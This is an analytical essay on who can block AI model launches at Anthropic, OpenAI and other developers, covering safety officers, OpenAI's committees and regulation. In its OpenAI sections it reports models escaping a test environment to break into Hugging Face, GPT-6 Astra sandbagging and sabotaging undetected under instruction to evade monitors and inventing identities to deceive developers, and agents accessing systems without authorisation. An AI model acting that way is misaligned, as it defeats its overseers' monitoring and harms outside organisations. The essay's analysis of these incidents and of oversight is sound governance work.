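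Under the three lines model, an executive who helps lead the work of building AI models belongs to the first line. A bank supervisor would be uneasy about that arrangement, because an OCC rule keeps risk staff separate from revenue-earning units. A chief science officer who blocks a launch may also be holding back the work of people who report to him.

Having a co-founder in the role also has advantages. A co-founder understands the models far better than an outsider hired to check them, so staff would find it harder to hide a worrying test result. A chief executive would also find it awkward to dismiss a co-founder for objecting, whatever the policy's terms. A co-founder may therefore have much more authority in practice than the policy's few lines confer. A future officer without that standing might have much less influence with the same formal powers.

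Anthropic seems to have expected the officer to be senior. Employees who want to report a breach must be able to go to at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO", which suggests that some executives might report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive.

### The delays announced on 30 November 2026

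In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several decisions to hold back models, and some news reports conflated them. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that one decision was to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

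Two other decisions concern models that Anthropic had already trained. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until the company sufficiently improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The six-week period applies only to the training delay.

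The public accounts mostly attribute these decisions to the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) refers to actions that "we have taken", and Johnson writes that the company decided. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the releases. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the training delay to the chief executive in its headline but to Anthropic in the article.

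The policy allowed these delays. Since version 3.1, it has made clear that the company may pause development or deployment even when no commitment requires it. But the delays don't show whether the officer has a veto, because a chief executive can decide to wait under either reading of the policy. A clearer test would be a launch that the chief executive wanted and the officer refused.

### Whether the company can restrain itself

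Amodei defends Anthropic's approach by arguing that a leading company can make its rivals more careful by example. When job candidates and customers choose Anthropic for a safety practice, other developers have a reason to copy it. He writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

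David Karpf doubts that any AI company can be relied on in this way. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between bank regulators and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models, because regulators, unlike METR, can impose serious penalties.

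Karpf's objection also applies to the RSO, since the officer works for the company and, if a co-founder, probably owns part of it. It is less persuasive as a claim that companies never restrain themselves, because the November delays held back models that Anthropic could have sold. Outsiders lack assurance that the company would do the same if the cost were higher.

Anthropic accepts part of this. It writes in version 3.4 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. Amodei also wants laws that would block developers from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

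Other critics think the delays are too short, whoever decides on them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. If so, even an RSO with an undisputed veto could do only a small part of what is needed, because the officer can hold back only Anthropic's models.

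## How OpenAI and other AI developers divide the decision

At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their designee decides. A committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, can delay or halt the release. OpenAI has no single officer like Anthropic's RSO, whose approval a launch may need. It has published fairly detailed rules for the advisory group and the chief executive, but not the exact terms of the committee's power, which is the strongest of the three checks.

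### The advisory group and the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers launches that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model rated High in biology could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical poses an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards even during development.

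Before a launch, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones.

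At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated deputy makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. They can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

Suppose the advisory group finds that a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests and recommends delaying the launch until the filter stops 99%. The chief executive can launch the model anyway. The group has at most a weak right to be consulted, since the chief executive doesn't have to wait for its opinion. The directors' committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. But the framework gives the group no explicit right to take its objection to the directors, and nobody has a specific duty to tell them that the chief executive has rejected a recommendation.

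The group has little protection against dismissal either. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. OpenAI wants rotation to bring in new perspectives and reappointments to preserve experience. The short terms also let a chief executive who dislikes the group's advice replace its members within a year without dismissing anyone.

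The group does control the scope of the framework, because it makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether a model is covered. Anthropic's policy leaves more room for argument about which launches its officer must approve. It is also harder to overrule OpenAI's group in private, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

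As an exception, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework doesn't require the board to approve a decision that relies on this kind of argument.

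### A second framework, for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers much smaller disasters than the first, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

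This depends on somebody judging what is acceptable, although it reads like an automatic block. The document doesn't name that person but refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the decision to the chief executive. The advisory group's recommendations inform the written justification for a launch, and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for EU purposes.

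Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks this second framework, which the campaign calls a watered-down version of the first. The second framework doesn't make the advisory group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, and it applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases to the public. It also omits the promise to stop developing a Critical model until adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI responds that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but the advisory group's duties mostly appear in that document, which has less legal force.

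### The directors' committee

The Safety and Security Committee began by making recommendations to the board. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee would, "along with the full board", have authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. It is unclear from that wording whether the committee could do so alone. An Associated Press interview with Kolter, published in Fortune (2025), described a four-person panel that can halt a release it finds unsafe. The panel's remit is wider than the Preparedness Framework's because it includes chatbots that damage users' mental health.

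Until late October 2025, the committee's power to halt a release rested on OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI then turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as shareholders, overseen by a non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before allowing the change. When the company's directors decide about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee is part of the non-profit's board and can require safeguards, including halting a release. Only the non-profit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

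OpenAI made these commitments to state officials, so it can't drop them just by rewriting a policy, and the attorneys general have grounds to act if it breaks them. The commitments protect the committee's authority and the directors' duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain describes no concession that turns the advisory group's recommendation into a veto.

Not For Private Gain says that the committee has an approval right over OpenAI's safety and security actions, but OpenAI has not published the contract. It is therefore unclear whether a model has to wait for the committee's approval or can be released unless the members intervene. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security decisions.

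Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is some evidence that the committee uses its power. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. These requests resemble the revisions that research ethics committees ask for. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or how many it reviewed. It is also unclear whether managers could have turned down a formal request.

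The committee's members are part-time directors who rely on what the company tells them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and noted that every non-profit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements require that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director sit only on the non-profit's board.

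OpenAI probably met that requirement in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone with that view is unlikely to approve launches out of habit, but he is only one member of the committee.

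### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had expected to add these to the framework before any model reached that rating, but the April 2025 version, which lacked them, was still in force.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on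 its largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It released the model two days later.

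Both sides of a launch debate could cite the test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models nearly impossible hacking tasks, with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users.

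On the other hand, about one trick request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, leaving other safeguards to catch it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. An adviser could reasonably have recommended either launching or waiting.

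OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September don't reveal who made the decision. Both attribute the judgement to "we", and neither mentions the advisory group or the directors' committee. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted the model to the US government for a voluntary review, but doesn't mention committee approval either. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for every major release, so its members presumably heard about Astra beforehand. They may have approved the launch or just not stopped it. These omissions aren't evidence that anyone bypassed the committee.

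The more serious criticism is about the standard the advisory group had to apply. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards instead of drawing on requirements it had already written. OpenAI could answer that it held back parts of Astra's development and release, and that its 1 September post did set out what a Critical model requires. The model must resist deliberate misuse, and OpenAI must be able to detect and contain any unauthorised actions the model takes.

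Range safety officers draw their lines on the map months before a launch, but OpenAI published its requirements two days before the release, together with its conclusion that Astra met them. An adviser who wanted to refuse would have had no earlier standard to cite.

### Stopping work before a launch

A right to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models responsible. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to one of these tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the directors' committee about these early signs.

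OpenAI has since made pausing the default in such cases. It explained in August that its monitoring system now alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, much as a range safety officer ends a flight after losing track of the rocket. The rule applies to training, testing and internal use, where a wrong block may waste a few hours of computing. OpenAI has announced no similar rule for launches, where a wrong block is far more expensive.

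### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. An agent that is asked to repair one program and also alters another without permission would fail in this way.

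This decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons. Like Anthropic's delays, though, it doesn't show who can make the company wait, because both reports attribute the choice to the company. The advisory group may have recommended against the release and persuaded the chief executive, or the committee may have asked for a delay. The researchers may also have lost confidence in the model before either body saw it.

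It also matters whether OpenAI's staff set a passing score before they tested GPT-6.1. If they did, the score worked like a launch commit criterion, and someone would have needed a reason to waive it. If leaders instead decided after seeing the results that they weren't good enough, a different chief executive could have launched with the same results.

OpenAI has been moving towards more formal procedures. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The aim is a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review before a model moves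 from research to use by staff and another before release. These reviews give an objector a set time to object and a written argument to challenge, but they amount to a veto only if a refusal stops the model from moving forward.

### Who does the testing

The advisory group and the committee both depend on the people who test the models. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

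According to Constantin, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The two accounts differ mainly on whether a group organised this way is still a team. In Constantin's original article, the significant change was that no single team had the whole picture any longer.

For launch decisions, the reporting line matters more than the name. Someone who tests a model for cyber risks and answers to the head of safety has some distance from the people who want to release it. If the tester's daily work and promotion depend instead on a research team with a launch date, an unwelcome result may reach the advisory group in softer words. OpenAI's statement supports the first description. But specialists who each see one subject could miss a danger that combines several, such as a model that is only moderately good at hacking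 but very good at evading its monitors. The advisory group would then have to piece the danger together from separate reports.

Testers also need to feel safe when they report bad news. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and the advisory group, they say that their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules were. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had jointly led the company's work on safety cases. They deny leaking information to the press. The letter gives only their side of a dispute about their own jobs, so it can't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But if they are right about how the dismissals affected colleagues, the committee will hear fewer objections, however much power it has to act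 on them.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, had earlier run a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed major new models before either company deployed them. Launches were supposed to need the board's approval.

In June 2024 the New York Times reported former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, but later confirmed that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

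The journalist Keach Hagey described two further incidents in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. In her account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, didn't need the safety board's review. When she checked, the company's top lawyer didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

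Nobody overrode a refusal by the safety board in any of these cases. Microsoft went ahead without asking, and the other two incidents concerned whether the board had given its approval or needed to. Even a perfectly worded veto can fail in this way. One technical remedy is to prevent engineers from switching on a new model for customers until the safety body has entered its approval in the release system. Nobody would then have to rely on a colleague's word that the approval exists.

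### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features that developers' policies share, meaning that developers intend some internal and external oversight of how they carry out their policies. The policies differ in how clearly they assign the launch decision.

Microsoft comes closest to giving people responsible for risk the power to block a launch, because the executives in charge of its AI governance programme must approve the release of a high-risk model. However, they make the decision themselves rather than check someone else's. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept the safety case before a general release, so that body formally has a veto. Amazon sends a worrying test result to its chief security officer and to the senior executive in charge of the team that built the model. Senior leaders then decide,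 and the chief security officer has no separate right to stop the launch.

The table describes the frameworks the five companies published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ. "Not stated" means the framework doesn't settle the point, but the company may still have an unpublished rule.

| Developer | Who assesses the risk | Who decides on the launch | Can a safety officer block it? | Who can override a block? |
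|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and write a safety case | An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate | The governance body can refuse; no individual officer has a stated veto | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Staff who test the model before and after adding safeguards | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Those executives can refuse; no separate officer has a stated veto | Not stated |
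| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon | An evaluation team, which reports dangerous results to senior executives | Senior leadership | Not stated; the chief security officer receives the report | Not stated |
| xAI | Staff, with a named owner planned for each major risk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

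## Arguments over giving AI safety officers a binding veto

Among the large AI developers' published rules, only Anthropic's can be read as giving one safety officer a veto over launches, and that reading is open to dispute. The argument for giving every such officer a binding veto has four premises:

1. Some AI launches can't be undone, so an objection has to take effect beforehand.
2. Commercial pressure makes executives too ready to launch.
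3. The safety officer judges the danger better than the executives do, or at least has less interest in the answer.
4. The veto would still hold when the pressure was greatest.

The case for a veto depends heavily on the claim about commercial pressure, because if executives weighed objections fairly, the officer would only need a right to delay the launch until they had heard them. The other three premises would make little difference if the company could remove the veto whenever it mattered.

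### Launches that can't be undone

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares releasing a model to selling a car. It argues that a carmaker that can't recall its cars was not in control when it shipped them. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in the same position once someone downloads them.

Most AI launches are less final. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, suggests that developers start with vetted users, widen access as they learn how the model behaves, and hold back the weights at first. Suppose a company gives a model to 20,000 vetted users for a month, and the model wrongly deletes files for one user in 5,000. The company would see about four cases and could fix the fault before releasing the model to 100 million people, about 20,000 of whom would otherwise lose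 files.

A trial like this is much worse at revealing deliberate misuse, because the company vets users to keep out anyone who might build a weapon. Switching the model off later wouldn't erase a weapon design it had already produced. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for particular steps, such as publishing weights or giving unvetted users access to a dangerous ability. An officer who could block only those steps would also do less damage when wrong, since the limited trial could continue.

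### Commercial pressure and rivals' launches

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Developers also have large financial commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. An executive with commitments on that scale has a strong reason to interpret an ambiguous test result optimistically.

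Jackson sees signs that investors are reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so commercial pressure may sometimes favor caution. But a company that holds back a model in September could give in and release it in December, when a rival is further ahead.

The main objection also concerns rivals. If one company's officer blocks a model and two competitors release similar ones, the veto may change only which companies make money. How far this is true depends on the danger. It is largely true of the cyberattack model in the earlier example, because rival models already offered the same help. It is less true if the danger is that a model itself runs out of control. Suppose each of three models has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that way within a year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5.9% with all three models and 4.0% with two, so blocking one removes about a third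 of the risk even if the rivals release theirs.

Someone has to decide which kind of danger a model poses and how much rivals' plans should count. A safety officer is well placed to judge the danger, but predicting what competitors will do is closer to an executive's job. An officer who has to ignore competitors may veto launches that would not have made the world more dangerous. But if the officer may consider competitors, the argument that they will launch anyway can justify almost any approval.

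Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that binding stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up, as a treaty comes into force after enough countries ratify it. That would answer the objection for the companies that sign, but the first willing company would have no binding stop until enough others joined.

### Whether the officer would judge better

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive developers. Jackson notes that the model also often seemed to know it was in a simulation. An executive could conclude from this that the model behaves badly only when nothing is at stake. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for such tests, still found the behaviour concerning, partly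 because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. A safety officer reading the same report would have no special way to tell which of them was right.

Sometimes nobody understands the evidence in time. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May, during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. An officer with a veto in May would probably have had the same logs and no more reason to act than the engineers did.

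It is therefore hard to argue that safety officers generally know better. Berg's mortgage study gives some support to the weaker claim that they are more independent. But an AI safety officer has far fewer past decisions to learn from than Berg's risk managers did, and could be independent and still wrong most of the time.

An officer with a veto can also block a launch when the tests are inconclusive, until somebody produces better evidence. This is sensible if the possible harm is very large and better evidence is obtainable, for example by running another month of tests. But if no available test could settle the question, the officer may block the model indefinitely for a reason that would apply equally to every later model.

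### Whether the veto would last

A chief executive may be able to dismiss the officer, and the protections against dismissal discussed earlier don't stop a company from abolishing the veto itself. The closest precedent is Anthropic's promise to pause. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise.

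GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor. Anthropic also said it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have triggered a pause or very expensive protections. The same problem applies to vetoes. If models rated "high risk" need the officer's approval and those rated "medium risk" don't, managers have a reason to argue for "medium".

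A veto that the company can abolish still has some force, because employees and customers might notice if the directors changed the policy just after the officer refused a model. Few companies would risk that for a minor upgrade, but a company might for a model on which its future depends. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that even a contract giving an outsider the power to stop a launch "binds least when it matters most", because a developer could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad.

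### Models used inside the company

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, gives it to 3,000 employees on 8 March, and asks the safety officer to approve its public release on 1 June. If the officer's veto covers only public release, the model will have spent twelve weeks writing code and running experiments before the officer can block anything.

A model can do harm in that time. During OpenAI's internal tests, agents set up a message board. OpenAI wiped it, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount both cases.

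A strict veto on release could increase the danger if no similar veto covered internal use. A company that couldn't release its strongest model could still use it to build the next one, and fewer outsiders could study how the unreleased model behaves.

But an officer can't approve every internal use. Engineers may change what their AI agents can reach dozens of times a day, and a veto over each change would halt work or make the officer's approval a formality. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short published list of actions that someone could stop: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. A company could add the first day ordinary staff get access. If a system acts faster than people can respond, Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat the decision to let it run as irreversible and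 require two people to approve it beforehand.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single large project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. It recommends a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe before training, after training and before internal use, and forecasts the risk several steps ahead. The team only estimates risk, so someone else would have to decide to stop if the risk was too high. The forecasts could still make a veto more useful, because an officer who warns in January that a model due in June will need better containment gives engineers five months to build it.

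### What researchers have proposed

Most researchers who write about AI companies' governance recommend a senior risk officer, but few recommend giving that officer a veto. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The survey ran in April and May 2023, before any developer had published a policy like Anthropic's. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and on average agreed with every one.

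Ranked by strength of agreement, having at least two people make critical decisions came 23rd, appointing a chief risk officer came 27th, and treating internal use like public release came only 45th. None of the statements addressed whether the risk officer should be able to block a launch. The two-person rule would give each person a veto if both had to agree, but both could work for the product team. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their statements were abstract and that more precise ones might have produced different answers. Respondents who agreed that a company should have a risk officer might not agree that the officer should be able to overrule its founder.

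Schuett also co-wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), which does consider binding decisions. It suggests that a company's directors could override the ethics board if they reached the same voting majority. If the ethics board blocked a model by eight votes to two, for example, 80% of the directors would have to vote to release it. A narrow objection would then be easier to override than a nearly unanimous one, an advantage that a single officer's veto lacks. But the paper warns that it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A contract could bind a company to an outside board's decisions, though many companies would oppose giving up that much power. The only existing example the paper gives is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts rather than launches.

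A later paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), argues more directly against a veto. It recommends a chief risk officer who advises and challenges senior managers but doesn't make risk decisions, because doing both jobs creates a conflict of interest. For example, an officer who approved a model may be slow to admit later that it is dangerous. This worry is reasonable for approvals but weaker for refusals, since an officer who blocks a model has no launch to defend.

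Anthropic's officer oversees the policy and helps decide on launches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier version of the company's policy at 44% for decision-making. The policy received 75% for its rules on go/no-go decisions and 0% for a management risk committee, which it didn't mention. The 75% looks generous, because the rules left unclear what would happen if the chief executive and the officer disagreed.

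The most explicit proposal for a risk officer's veto comes from finance. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the misuse of mathematical models in economics, suggests that any material change in a company's risk should require the chief risk officer's written authorisation in advance. The officer would report to the board and be paid according to the company's stability instead of its profits. The company could dismiss the officer if its risk strayed from an agreed level. The paper accepts that this would cause conflict with senior managers and describes that conflict as the purpose of the arrangement. Managers and directors would also have to choose the measures of risk beforehand, which is much harder for an AI developer than for a bank.

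GovAI suggested in 2026 that Anthropic could require the board's approval before deploying the most capable models. Directors are harder for a chief executive to replace than an officer, but they know less about the model.

### What the EU, California and New York require

None of the three sets of rules appears to require a developer to give a named officer the power to block a launch, but they differ in how precisely they assign responsibility.

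The EU's code is the most detailed. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a board committee or independent body should oversee the most serious risks, and the executives who run research and products should be responsible for managing them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, should monitor how the company manages them and must not also run research or product development. A chief science officer who is also the safety officer, as Anthropic's reportedly was in 2024, wouldn't fit that description, although a company may be able to satisfy the code in another way.

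A developer that signs the code also promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This commitment to stop otherwise covers internal use too, but the company chooses who decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must explain to the EU's AI Office how it reached the decision. If the chief executive finds the risks acceptable and the chief risk officer doesn't, whose view prevails depends on the company's own rules.

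*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover "internal governance practices", but the law doesn't require a risk officer. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

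SB 53 could still give a voluntary veto some legal force, because a developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework required the safety officer's approval, launching without it would break the law. But the developer would have 30 days to publish a changed framework and its justification, so it could apparently drop the veto and launch the next day, before publishing either. Anthropic has also written a separate document to meet its legal obligations, as GovAI points out, so the officer's role in its better-known policy may not be enforceable in this way.

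The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that version. The final version was signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is closer to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

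Anthropic proposed a transparency law under which each developer would name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for its safety framework. Before deploying a model, the developer would also have to confirm that it had implemented the framework. The proposal has the company make this confirmation, but if the law required the officer to sign it personally, the officer could block a launch by refusing.

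### Whether a company should decide at all

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the choice was OpenAI's. Some of his reasons are specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models and seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also argues that every developer has a financial reason to release the best model, and that the companies that are behind have the most to gain from ignoring safety concerns. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. On this view, giving the safety officer a veto would wrongly leave the decision with the company, since the officer works there.

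One reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. But the company would keep that power even if a government could also block a launch. Either could stop a launch, but neither could force one, much as a captain and a dispatcher can each keep an aircraft on the ground.

OpenAI has taken a middle position. In June 2026 it proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators shouldn't decide whether companies may deploy them (CSO Online, *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance*, 2026). The government would then have no more power over a launch than a risk officer who can only advise. The evaluations would help if companies mostly launch dangerous models out of ignorance, but would do much less if they launch them because of competition.

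A more practical reply comes from *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), which argues that a developer may deserve an emergency veto over catastrophic deployments because it may notice a jump in ability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, that its business customers couldn't detect in time. This is a good reason to let developers stop a launch, but not to let them go ahead without anyone else's agreement.

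Governments may also lack the staff to judge whether a model is safe. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments. An understaffed regulator could approve whatever it receives or delay safe models for months. A regulator could also block a model for political reasons.

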